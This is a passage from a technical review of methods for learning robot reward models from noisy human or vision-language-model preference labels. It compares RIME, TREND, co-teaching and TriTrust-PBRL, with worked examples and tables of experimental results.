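| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
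| 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

A loss threshold can perfectly separate correct labels from wrong ones only if every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one. This requires $1-e^{-\rho} < e^{-\rho}$, or $\rho < \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At ρ = 0.3, for example, correct labels have losses of up to 0.3 and wrong ones have losses of at least 1.35, so any threshold in between works. At ρ = 1, the two ranges overlap.

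The theorem's condition is very demanding. A loss below ln 2 on a correctly labelled pair means that the model gives the better segment a probability above one half, so the guarantee holds only if the model already ranks every such pair correctly. In that case, the threshold would not be needed to find the wrong labels. The theorem explains the shape of RIME's threshold, but evidence that the filter works has to come from experiments.

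### RIME's two thresholds

RIME keeps a label if its loss is below

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\text{KL}}.$$

The terms $-\ln\rho + \alpha\rho$ come from the bound, with α = 0.5 in all the main experiments. The true ρ is unknown because nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME instead uses the highest loss among the labels on which it last trained the model. This value starts at infinity, where αρ outweighs $\ln\rho$, so every label passes the filter at first.

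RIME's simpler formula also works better than the exact bound when ρ is large. At ρ = 4, the exact bound would set the threshold at 0.02 and discard almost every label, while RIME's formula sets it at 0.61.

The last term makes the filter more tolerant when the robot's behaviour is changing. $s_{\text{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the losses, which tends to rise when the labels cover movements that are new to the reward model. Adding it raises the threshold, so the filter keeps more of the correct labels on new movements. Its weight $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls steadily, reaching 1 after 60 epochs on the walking tasks and 600 on the robot arm. The filter is therefore most lenient early on, when the model's predictions are least reliable.

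RIME reverses labels whose loss is above a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$. A loss this high means that the model assigns a probability below 0.001 to the segment the teacher chose. RIME discards labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds.

For example, if ρ = 0.5, $s_{\text{KL}}$ = 0.3 and $\beta_t$ = 2, the lower threshold is 0.69 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 1.54. RIME would then treat three labels as follows.

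| Probability of the segment the label favours | Loss | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | Keep |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | Discard |
| 0.0004 | 7.82 | Reverse |

A loss of 1.54 corresponds to a probability of 0.21, so at this setting RIME also keeps labels that mildly contradict the model. RIME stores the teacher's original answers and sorts all of them again after each labelling session, so it can reuse a label it discarded early once the predictions change.

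Reversing a label has little immediate effect. In the example, the reversed label favours a segment to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9996, so its pull on the reward gap is only 0.0004. Cheng and colleagues argue that reversing uses data that would otherwise be discarded and makes the model's predictions more confident. Whether the added confidence helps or does harm depends on whether the model is right about these pairs.

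### The warm start

A filter that depends on the reward model's predictions works badly while those predictions are still poor, and its early mistakes can lead to later ones. RIME therefore begins training the reward model before the teacher has given any labels. During the exploration period, PEBBLE's robot receives a bonus $r$ for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME rescales this bonus to the reward model's output range of −1 to 1:

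$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r - \bar r}{3\,\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses, and cuts off values outside the range. A state whose bonus is 1.5 standard deviations above average gets a score of 0.5. The reward model learns to predict these scores by minimising the squared error.

The robot trains on the same rescaled bonus, so the critic and the reward model agree when the first labels arrive. RIME can then keep both the policy and the critic, whereas PEBBLE resets the critic. The warm start reduced the drop in performance after exploration and made the recovery faster.

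Cheng and colleagues also expect the warm start to improve the first filtering decisions, because the model contains more information than random weights. This is less certain, because the bonus measures how unusual a state is, which has no direct connection with what the teacher wants. A label that contradicts the bonus therefore isn't necessarily suspicious. The warm start's benefit may come mostly from preserving the policy and critic. The experiments switch the whole warm start on or off, so they can't separate the two effects.

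### Results against PEBBLE

The main experiments cover six tasks and five error rates from 10% to 30%, with a mistake teacher and ten runs per condition. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with five runs and a fixed label budget for each task. Each cell in the table gives PEBBLE's score first and RIME's second. The 2024 column shows averages over all five error rates, with success rates for the robot arm. The 2026 columns show returns for every task.

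| Task | 2024, average | 2026, ε = 0.1 | 2026, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 / 838 | 864 / 848 | 535 / 363 |
| Cheetah | 605 / 602 | 635 / 652 | 466 / 473 |
| Quadruped | 209 / 416 | 268 / 575 | 130 / 313 |
| Button Press | 50% / 86% | 2,216 / 3,806 | 259 / 2,782 |
| Sweep Into | 19% / 52% | 850 / 3,467 | 115 / 1,718 |
| Hammer | 26% / 42% | 2,478 / 4,058 | 437 / 2,391 |

Both laboratories found large gains on Quadruped and on all three arm tasks. In the newer experiments on Button Press with 30% wrong labels, RIME's return is more than ten times PEBBLE's, with a wide gap between the two methods' runs. These results are the best evidence that filtering works under uniform noise.

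Neither laboratory found a gain on Cheetah. The reason is unclear, since wrong labels do lower PEBBLE's return there.

RIME's gain on Walker in the 2024 results did not appear in the replication. PEBBLE had the higher return at 30% there, but the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that RIME does harm on this task. Part of the original gain also had little to do with wrong labels, since RIME reached 959 on Walker and PEBBLE 877 even with an oracle teacher, probably because of RIME's warm start.

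The oracle results also show that the filter does little harm when the teacher is reliable. With correct labels, RIME's average was at least as high as PEBBLE's on all four tasks that Cheng and colleagues tested, including 678 against 620 on Quadruped and 56% against 37% on Hammer.

RIME's advantage over the simpler ADT is much less clear. At ε = 0.3, RIME leads by 6 points on Quadruped and 6 percentage points on Button Press, and both leads are far too small to rule out chance. On Walker it leads by 169 points (741 against 572), which is less than two standard errors even if both averages come from ten runs. ADT had the advantage of a cap that matched the true error rate. Still, much of the improvement over PEBBLE on Quadruped and Button Press seems to come from dropping the labels with the highest loss, regardless of how the cutoff is set.

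### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with some parts removed, using five runs per condition. In the table, "discard" refers to the lower threshold and "reverse" to the upper one.

| Version | Walker, ε = 0.1 | Walker, ε = 0.3 | Button Press, ε = 0.1 | Button Press, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
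| Discard and reverse | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reverse | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Warm start and discard | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the warm start alone adds 52 points and the two thresholds alone add 26, but together they add 310. The full method beats each partial version by more than 2.5 standard errors, so combining them probably matters. On Button Press, most of the gain comes from the thresholds, which add 43 percentage points without the warm start.

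The label schedule may explain this. A bad start is harmful on Walker, which has ten labelling sessions, while the 200 sessions on Button Press leave plenty of time to recover.

The evidence for reversing labels is weaker. Adding it to the warm start and the lower threshold raises all four averages, but the largest gain, from 51% to 80% on Button Press, is only 1.6 times its standard error. Adding it to the warm start alone lowers the success rate on Button Press at ε = 0.1 from 92.7% to 89.8% in Cheng and colleagues' table, although they write that reversing always brought some improvement. That drop could easily be due to chance.

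They also compared the moving lower threshold with five fixed ones at ε = 0.3:

| Lower threshold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 98 | 179 | 256 | 468 | 325 | 741 |
| Button Press | 36.8% | 64.8% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

A filter with a badly chosen threshold can be worse than no filter. On Walker, PEBBLE reached 431 without a filter, well above its results with fixed thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When the model rates both options in a pair as equally likely to be preferred, either label has a loss of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 discards it. The model then trains only on labels it already predicts fairly well.

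The moving threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press. On Walker, fixed thresholds close to these values did much worse, and even the best fixed threshold was 2.6 standard errors behind. This suggests that being lenient early in training matters more on Walker than the final threshold. On Button Press, the moving threshold beat the best fixed one by less than one standard error.

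Another experiment replaced the spread of the losses, the term that makes the threshold more tolerant, with the disagreement between the three reward networks. This worked less well on Walker, even though disagreement can differ from pair to pair and so might have picked out unfamiliar movements more precisely. Cheng and colleagues suggest that disagreement jumps whenever new labels arrive, which makes the filter too tolerant of them.

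### Few labels and high error rates

With the smaller label budgets and 30% wrong labels, RIME doesn't always beat PEBBLE. It scores 493 to PEBBLE's 230 on Walker, but 117 to PEBBLE's 125 on Quadruped, and on Hammer it succeeds in 1.8% of attempts, compared with 15.7% for PEBBLE. The gap on Hammer is about 2.5 standard errors, so filtering may well have lowered the success rate there.

More labels help RIME far more than they help PEBBLE. Doubling the number of labels at this error rate adds 41 percentage points to RIME's success rate on Button Press and 184 points to its return on Quadruped, while PEBBLE improves little on either task. This is probably because the reward model needs enough labels before its predictions can separate correct labels from wrong ones. After that, each new label both trains the model and improves the filter.

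At still higher error rates, extra labels help much less. The next table shows RIME's average returns with 1,000 and 10,000 labels for the conditions that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Task and budget | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.45 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 labels | 647 | 498 | 164 | – |
| Walker, 10,000 labels | – | 555 | 313 | 217 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 labels | 404 | 247 | – | – |
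| Cheetah, 10,000 labels | 504 | 393 | – | – |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that RIME fails when 45% of the labels are wrong on Walker and when 40% are wrong on Cheetah, even with ten times as many labels. The Walker result strongly supports this, since the return of 313 is less than 100 points above the return from labels that contain no information. "Fails" is a strong word for the Cheetah result, because more labels raise the return from 247 to 393, although 393 is still far below RIME's average of 602 at the lower error rates.

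The small-loss principle stops working as the error rate ε approaches 50%, because correct and wrong labels then have similar losses. At ε = 0.1, a model that has memorised no mistakes gives the correct preference a probability of about 0.9 for a typical pair, so correct labels have a loss of 0.11 and wrong ones a loss of 2.30. At ε = 0.45, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. RIME's threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker, which is above both losses, so a filter with that threshold would keep the wrong labels too.

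### Filtering by the model's own predictions

A filter of this kind compares each label with a model that learned from the same labels. If the model has learned a mistake, correct labels that contradict it look suspicious. In the earlier example of the overrated crouch, the correct label has a loss of 4.6, so RIME will usually discard it. If the model's confidence in the crouch rises above 0.999, RIME reverses the correct label, which adds another wrong label in favor of crouching.

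RIME reduces this risk by starting with a lenient threshold, keeping labels that contradict the model only mildly, and reconsidering every label in each session. Other labels on similar movements can therefore correct the model, which allows the filter to restore the discarded labels. But this works only if enough of these other labels pass the filter. At the final threshold of 0.711 on Button Press, the filter keeps a label only if the model gives the chosen segment a probability of at least 0.49, so by that stage it mostly keeps labels that agree with the model and discards the rest.

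An experiment in *TREND* suggests that the circularity hurts performance. On Hammer with 40% wrong labels, reward models that each selected their own low-loss labels did better than PEBBLE without a filter, but worse than models that selected labels for one another.

The risk is greater when errors are not random, because the model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule. In tests from 2026, Li and colleagues report that RIME often did worse when the errors depended on the segments, and Hosseini and colleagues report that it handled a consistently contrary teacher poorly.

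### Settings to choose

RIME adds five settings to PEBBLE's own: α, the upper threshold, and the initial value, final value and rate of decline of $\beta_t$. Of these, Cheng and colleagues changed only the rate of decline across the main experiments, making it ten times lower on the robot arm. They list the extra tuning among the method's limitations.

In their tests on Walker, with 1,000 labels at ε = 0.3, the results were sensitive to $\beta_t$. Training is short there, so if the filter stays lenient too long, little time is left to remove wrong labels. They advise anyone who raises the initial $\beta_t$ to make it decline faster as well, so that it reaches its minimum within a third to a half of training.

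The best upper threshold also depends on the task. On Walker, a threshold of $4\ln 10$, which reverses only labels to which the model gives a probability below one in 10,000, worked better than the standard $3\ln 10$. With a human teacher, there is no ground-truth return to guide this choice.

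## Reward models that select labels for one another, with a few demonstrations

A reward model that filters its own training labels tends to keep the mistakes it has learned and drop the correct labels that contradict them. One remedy is to train several reward models and have each select the labels for another. TREND does this with three reward models and adds a few demonstrations of the task.

### Why a second model filters better

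Suppose a reward model has begun to memorise a wrong label and gives the segment marked as preferred a probability of 0.75. The label's loss is then only 0.29. A second model with different starting weights may not have memorised that label and may give the same segment a probability of 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. If the cutoff lies between the two losses, the first model would keep the label and the second would drop it.

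Having reward models select labels for one another works only for mistakes that the models don't share. Different starting weights change which individual labelling errors a network memorises, but if a teacher consistently misjudges one kind of movement, every model learns the same wrong rule.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on reward models that compare answers from language models. They reversed 40% of the training labels and measured how often each reward model preferred the better answer in a separate test. Some versions also sorted the training pairs from easy to hard.

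| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter, unsorted | 64.4% |
| No filter, sorted | 71.5% |
| One model selects its own labels | 67.6% |
| Two models select for each other, unsorted | 72.3% |
| Two models select for each other, sorted | 74.4% |

The model that selected labels for itself did worse than one that trained on every label in sorted order, both with 20% of the labels reversed and with none reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its existing errors.

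### Co-teaching in image classification

The idea comes from *Co-teaching* (2018), in which Han, Yao and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks side by side on data with many wrong labels. Training on each small batch of images takes three steps.

1. Each network computes the loss of every image in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one selected.

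At first both networks keep the whole batch, because they haven't yet memorised any errors. Over ten passes through the data, the share they drop rises to the error rate, which the experiments treat as known. Han and colleagues compare the exchange to students asking classmates to check their exam papers for mistakes they would overlook themselves.

They tested co-teaching on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The self-selecting method in the table is a version of MentorNet that trains a single network on the images on which its own loss is low.

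| Wrong labels | No filter | Self-selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The exchange helps most when one wrong answer is almost as common as the right one. In the top row, the correct class leads its rival by 10 percentage points, while in the middle row it leads every other class by about 44. A preference between two segments has only one possible wrong answer, so at ε = 0.4 the correct answer leads by 20 points. By this measure, robot preferences are closer to the top row, where co-teaching gained most.

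Selecting cleaner labels explains only part of co-teaching's benefit. On handwritten digits with randomly spread label errors, the two methods selected equally clean labels, but co-teaching was slightly more accurate.

The benefit can also fade during training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the two networks gradually become alike, at which point co-teaching amounts to each network selecting labels for itself. Their version of co-teaching trains only on images that the two networks classify differently. On a 200-class image set with 50% of labels wrong, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2%. With 45% of labels changed to one particular wrong class, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.4% to 26.5%.

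### One cycle of TREND

TREND uses PEBBLE's three reward networks, which already start from different weights, and trains them on the labels in different orders. For every batch, each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss. Model 1 selects for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1.

The table shows an invented batch of ten labels, four of them wrong. Each number is the probability that a model gives to the segment labelled as preferred, so a high number means a low loss. Bold numbers mark the six labels each model selects.

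| Label | Correct? | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.78** |
| 2 | Yes | **0.80** | **0.75** | **0.82** |
| 3 | Yes | **0.74** | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| 4 | Yes | **0.70** | 0.45 | **0.72** |
| 5 | Yes | **0.66** | **0.68** | **0.69** |
| 6 | Yes | 0.42 | **0.64** | **0.61** |
| 7 | No | **0.75** | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 8 | No | 0.33 | **0.62** | 0.28 |
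| 9 | No | 0.25 | 0.36 | **0.58** |
| 10 | No | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Each model has memorised one wrong label and selects it along with five correct ones. After the exchange, model 1 trains on labels 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, model 2 on labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and model 3 on labels 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The error rate in each training set is 17% instead of 40%.

If each model selected its own labels, the error rate in this batch would be the same, but model 1 would train again on label 7, its own mistake, and miss label 6, a correct label that contradicts it. With the exchange, model 1 trains on label 6 and skips label 7. It also has to train on label 9, which is wrong and has a pull of 0.75 on its reward gap, compared with 0.25 for label 7. However, label 9 conflicts with what model 1 has learned from correct labels, so those labels counteract it.

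Label 7 can still return to model 1, but only if model 2 learns it well enough to select it for model 3, and model 3 then learns it well enough to select it for model 1.

### What the demonstrations add

TREND also uses a few recordings of an expert completing the task: one for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. These recordings replace PEBBLE's period of unlabelled exploration. Before any preference learning, TREND trains the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state, which is called behaviour cloning.

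Imitation continues once the labels arrive. For a recorded state $s$ and expert action $a$, the imitation loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. TREND adds it to the ordinary SAC loss for the policy:

$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + 4\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2.$$

Expert steps make up half of each training batch at the start and a quarter after 50,000 steps. The robot's own experience makes up the rest.

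The imitation term uses neither the reward model nor the critic, so wrong labels cannot affect it. If a faulty reward moves the arm away from the drawer handle, this term pulls the policy back towards the expert's movement. Demonstrations also improve the comparisons, because a teacher can see progress in clips of an arm that already reaches for the handle.

Demonstrations provide clean information that methods learning from labels alone lack. But someone must be able to perform the task with the robot, whereas a preference label only requires judging a result. A few demonstrations also cover few situations, since the arm's starting position and the goal vary between episodes. TREND did better than a policy trained only by imitation in every condition tested.

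### Results with a mistake teacher

*TREND* reports tests on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels wrong and five runs per condition. PEBBLE and RIME each ran in two versions, one without demonstrations and one with the same demonstrations as TREND. TREND had the highest success rate in all nine conditions. With 40% of labels wrong, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on every task. Its lead over the baselines that also had demonstrations was nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. Chance is unlikely to explain the two larger gaps, even with only five runs.

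A further test on Button Press at ε = 0.4 measured the effect of each component. PEBBLE failed completely. Peer selection alone raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the demonstration but without peer selection had some success but stayed well below the full method. Both components therefore matter on this task, and the single demonstration adds at least as much as peer selection. The 40% result is the one comparable with methods that use only labels.

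In the earlier Hammer comparison, self-selection did better than PEBBLE, which does not filter labels, but worse than peer selection. In the language-model experiment, however, self-selection did worse than sorted, unfiltered training. One possible reason for the difference is that PEBBLE learns almost nothing at the error rate used in the Hammer comparison, so even a biased filter is an improvement.

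On Hammer, peer selection raised the share of correct training labels from 60% to about 79% at an error rate of ε = 0.4, and from 80% to about 93% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.4, the models would keep about 47 correct labels and 13 wrong ones out of every 100.

The benefit of selection can be roughly estimated with the earlier formula for the effect of errors, by which $n$ labels carry about as much information as $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ perfect ones. If ε = 0.4 before filtering, 100 unfiltered labels are equivalent to 4 perfect ones and the 60 selected labels to about 20. If ε = 0.2, the values are 36 and 45, a much smaller gain. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes random errors, while the wrong labels that pass the filter are those to which the models assign high probability.

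### Labels from a vision-language model

*TREND* also includes a test in which the mistakes come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input, instead of being simulated. As in the earlier method RL-VLM-F, the model received pictures of two segments and a description of the task and chose the better segment. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of its answers were wrong, and the program skipped the few answers that expressed no preference.

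With these labels, RL-VLM-F opened the drawer in about 20% of attempts, or about 40% with one demonstration. TREND succeeded in about 90%. The paper's general settings give TREND two demonstrations on this task, so the comparison may slightly favour TREND. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both methods performed poorly. No selection rule can recover the right answers when half the labels are wrong, and the demonstrations weren't enough to compensate.

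Newer vision-language models can still give wrong labels. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal. The smallest model mislabeled 46% of the pairs and the largest 30%.

Better queries can reduce the need for demonstrations. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs that a vision-language model can probably tell apart. It also starts training with a rough reward function that such a model writes. On Drawer Open, it succeeded in 86% of attempts without demonstrations, compared with 34% for RL-VLM-F using the same labelling model. These figures aren't directly comparable with TREND's, because SPEAR compares single images and uses a different vision-language model. Like TREND, SPEAR depends on guidance other than preference labels. In a test with simulated labels, success fell from 88% to about 25% without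 both the rough reward and the schedule of random exploration that SPEAR adds.

### How many labels to keep

The share of labels to keep, like ADT's cap, depends on a guess about the error rate. TREND keeps 60%, which matches the share of correct labels at ε = 0.4, where its results are most striking. It uses the same setting at ε = 0.2, where each batch of ten contains about eight correct labels but each model trains on only six. There is no test with an oracle teacher, so it is unknown how much dropping 40% of the labels hurts performance when all of them are correct.

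On Hammer at ε = 0.4, *TREND* reports similar results when between 50% and 65% of labels are kept, with somewhat worse performance at the extremes. It recommends matching the share kept to the estimated proportion of correct labels. Other experiments differ on whether it is safer to keep too many labels or too few. Han and colleagues varied the share they dropped on handwritten digits with 45% of labels wrong. Accuracy was 67% when the share dropped was half the true error rate, 88% when it equaled the error rate, 98% at 1.25 times the error rate, and 69% at 1.5 times. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend dropping more labels than the estimated error rate implies, for example 40% when the estimate is 30%.

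Dropping too many labels did more harm in the language-model experiment than in the digit experiments. With 40% of labels reversed, Zhang and colleagues got their best accuracy, 74.4%, by dropping 30%, while dropping 40% reduced it to 69.8%. The digit experiments had 60,000 simple images, so more data could be dropped. Training a robot with few labels probably leaves less data to spare.

Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. With 10,000 labels, that means 500 checks, and an error rate of 30% could be estimated with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, there would be only 50 checks and the standard error would be about 6.5 points, so the estimate could easily be 20% or 40%. The method also needs a second teacher who is more reliable than the first.

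### Untested conditions

All of TREND's experiments use a robot arm. Walking tasks would be a harder test of peer selection, because Walker and Cheetah typically get 1,000 labels or fewer and each model would train on only 60% of every batch. Demonstrations may also be harder to obtain, because controlling the twelve joint torques of a four-legged robot is much more difficult than guiding an arm's hand and gripper towards a drawer.

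Independent evidence for TREND is also missing. Li and colleagues left it out of their 2026 comparison because they found no open-source code for it. Independent tests matter because RIME's results on Walker changed considerably when Li and colleagues repeated the experiments.

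## Learning which annotators to trust

Reward models that select labels for one another aren't protected from consistent mistakes. For example, one of the annotators (the teachers who share the labelling) may misread the instructions and always pick the worse segment. If the program records who gave each label, it can check each annotator's answers together and find patterns that no single answer would show.

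Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 pairs each. Ana gets 10 wrong, Ben guesses and gets 50 wrong, and Cleo, who has confused the two buttons, gets 90 wrong. Half of the 300 labels are wrong, so they contain no information unless we know who gave each one. If we do, we can apply the earlier formula to each annotator separately. It values $n$ labels with error rate $\varepsilon$ at about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ perfect ones. Ana's labels are therefore worth about 64 perfect ones, Ben's 0, and Cleo's also 64, because reversing Cleo's answers leaves only 10 wrong. A filter that discards Cleo's labels loses half of the usable information.

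### Two models from crowd ranking

Researchers who rank documents or products from many people's comparisons met this problem before robotics did. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds one number per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. This number, $\eta_k$, is the probability that annotator $k$ reports the true preference. If $\Delta s$ is the difference between the scores of two items, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probability that the annotator prefers the first item is

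$$\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta s) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta s).$$

A perfect annotator has $\eta_k = 1$, one who guesses has $\eta_k = 0.5$, and one who always reverses the preference has $\eta_k = 0$. When $\eta_k = 0.5$, the formula gives one half for every pair, so a guesser's labels don't affect the scores. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time amounts to setting $\eta_k = 0.95$ for everyone.

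The other model, from Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, gives each annotator a signed sensitivity $\gamma_k$ to the score gap:

$$\sigma(\gamma_k\,\Delta s).$$

The size of $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply the annotator distinguishes items, and a negative sign means the annotator reverses the order. The table shows the probability of preferring the better item under each model.

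| Annotator | Crowd-BT, gap 1 | Crowd-BT, gap 4 | Signed, gap 1 | Signed, gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (η = 0.9 or γ = 1) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Guessing (η = 0.5 or γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed (η = 0.1 or γ = −1) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In Crowd-BT, a reliable annotator still mislabels about one in ten pairs in which one option is clearly better, as B-Pref's mistake teacher does. If the model instead gives each annotator a signed sensitivity, a reliable annotator's errors become rare as the gap in quality between the options grows, as they do for B-Pref's stochastic teacher.

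Knowing who gave each label helps only a little when annotators are fairly careful. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 answers about 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley-Terry model and 66.9% for the plain model after a majority vote on each pair.

### Trust values in TriTrust-PBRL

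Crowd-BT and the signed model estimate scores for a fixed list of items, whereas a robot keeps producing new segments. TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), the 2026 method of Hosseini and colleagues, therefore puts the signed sensitivity into PEBBLE's reward learning. All annotators share one reward model, and each has a trust value $\alpha_k$. If $\Delta R$ is the learned total reward of the first segment minus that of the second, the probability that annotator $k$ prefers the first is

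$$\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R).$$

Training adjusts the reward model and the trust values together, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first segment and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the trust value is a sum over that annotator's pairs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R.$$

Each term multiplies a prediction error by the reward gap, so an annotator's answers count more on clear pairs than on close ones.

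Suppose the learned reward already ranks segments correctly, the first segment scores 2 higher than the second in every pair, and all trust values are 0.5. The model then predicts that each annotator prefers the better segment with probability $\sigma(0.5 \times 2) = 0.73$. Ana preferred it 90% of the time, so her average gradient is $(0.73 - 0.90) \times 2 = -0.34$. Because this gradient is negative, gradient descent raises her trust value.

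| Annotator | Share of correct answers | Average gradient at α = 0.5 | Trust value | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | −0.34 | rises | 1.10 |
| Ben | 50% | +0.46 | falls | 0 |
| Cleo | 10% | +1.26 | falls below zero | −1.10 |

A trust value stops changing when the predicted agreement with the reward matches the annotator's record. Ana's settles at α = 1.10, where $\sigma(2\alpha) = 0.9$. Ben's moves towards zero from either side, because a positive value predicts too much agreement and a negative value predicts too little.

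The trust values then affect how each label changes the reward. The gradient of one label's loss with respect to the reward gap is $\alpha_k[\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y]$. When Ana correctly prefers the first segment, this equals $1.10 \times (0.90 - 1) = -0.11$, which widens the gap in that segment's favour. When Cleo prefers the second, the gradient is $-1.10 \times (0.10 - 0) = -0.11$, so her label has the same effect as Ana's. The gradient for Ben's labels is zero, so they don't change the reward.

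These gradients give the average direction for a fixed reward. During training, the reward also changes and each update uses a small random batch of labels, so the calculation doesn't guarantee that the trust values will separate.

### Stabilising the two updates

Training directly on this loss causes trouble at both ends. TTP starts every trust value at 0.01, and since that value multiplies the gradient on the reward, the reward model would hardly learn at first. Later, a consistent annotator's trust could grow without limit, and that person's few mistakes would then dominate the reward updates. TTP therefore uses a bounded and rescaled value,

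$$\tilde\alpha_k = \tanh(\alpha_k), \qquad \bar\alpha_k = \frac{\tilde\alpha_k}{\max_j |\tilde\alpha_j|}.$$

After rescaling, the largest absolute value is always 1. All the values start at 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In the example, the final values are 1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −1 for Cleo.

Because Ben's trust also starts at 1, Ben's guesses still affect the reward while that trust is falling. To suppress them sooner, TTP multiplies each annotator's reward loss by a weight $w_k = K|\tilde\alpha_k| / \sum_j |\tilde\alpha_j|$, where $K$ is the number of annotators. Once Ben's trust is a quarter of Ana's, a label from Ben affects the reward only a sixteenth as strongly as one from Ana with the same prediction error. Cleo keeps full weight because the weight depends on the size of the trust value, not its sign.

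The weights depend on the trust values, so the reward loss could now alter trust merely by changing the weights. TTP prevents this with two separate losses. In the formulas below, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and a star marks a quantity that the program holds fixed:

$$L_R = \text{mean}\big[w_k^*\,\ell(\bar\alpha_k^*\,\Delta R)\big], \qquad L_A = \text{mean}\big[\ell(\bar\alpha_k\,\Delta R^*)\big].$$

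$L_R$ updates only the reward model, and $L_A$ updates only the trust values.

The weights made a large difference when Hosseini and colleagues tested Walker with two reliable annotators, two guessers and one reversed annotator. The return levelled off at about 550 with bounded and rescaled trust but no weights, and reached about 950 once the weights were added. When they replaced signed trust with Crowd-BT's probability of a correct answer, keeping the same reward network, the return levelled off at about 850 and fell to roughly 700 late in training. This comparison favours TTP, however, because the simulated annotators followed the signed formula. Crowd-BT's formula would better fit annotators who sometimes press the wrong button on obvious pairs.

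### The sign ambiguity

The predictions depend only on the product $\alpha_k \Delta R$. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves each product unchanged, so both solutions fit the labels equally well. In the example, one solution gives Ana a positive trust value and Cleo a negative one, and the other swaps the signs. A policy trained on the wrong solution learns the opposite of the intended behaviour, so on Walker it would earn reward for falling over. With one reliable and one reversed annotator, the labels cannot determine which solution is correct.

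In a larger group, TTP depends on reliable annotators outnumbering those whose labels are reversed. It starts with a reward of zero for every state and equal trust in every annotator, so the first updates follow whichever side has more annotators. As the reward comes to agree with that side, its trust in those annotators rises, which pushes the reward further in the same direction.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial trajectories with a known reward, without a robot. Each annotator labelled a separate set of 256 pairs. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct orientation in 200 runs.

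| Annotators | Large random initial reward | Zero initial reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

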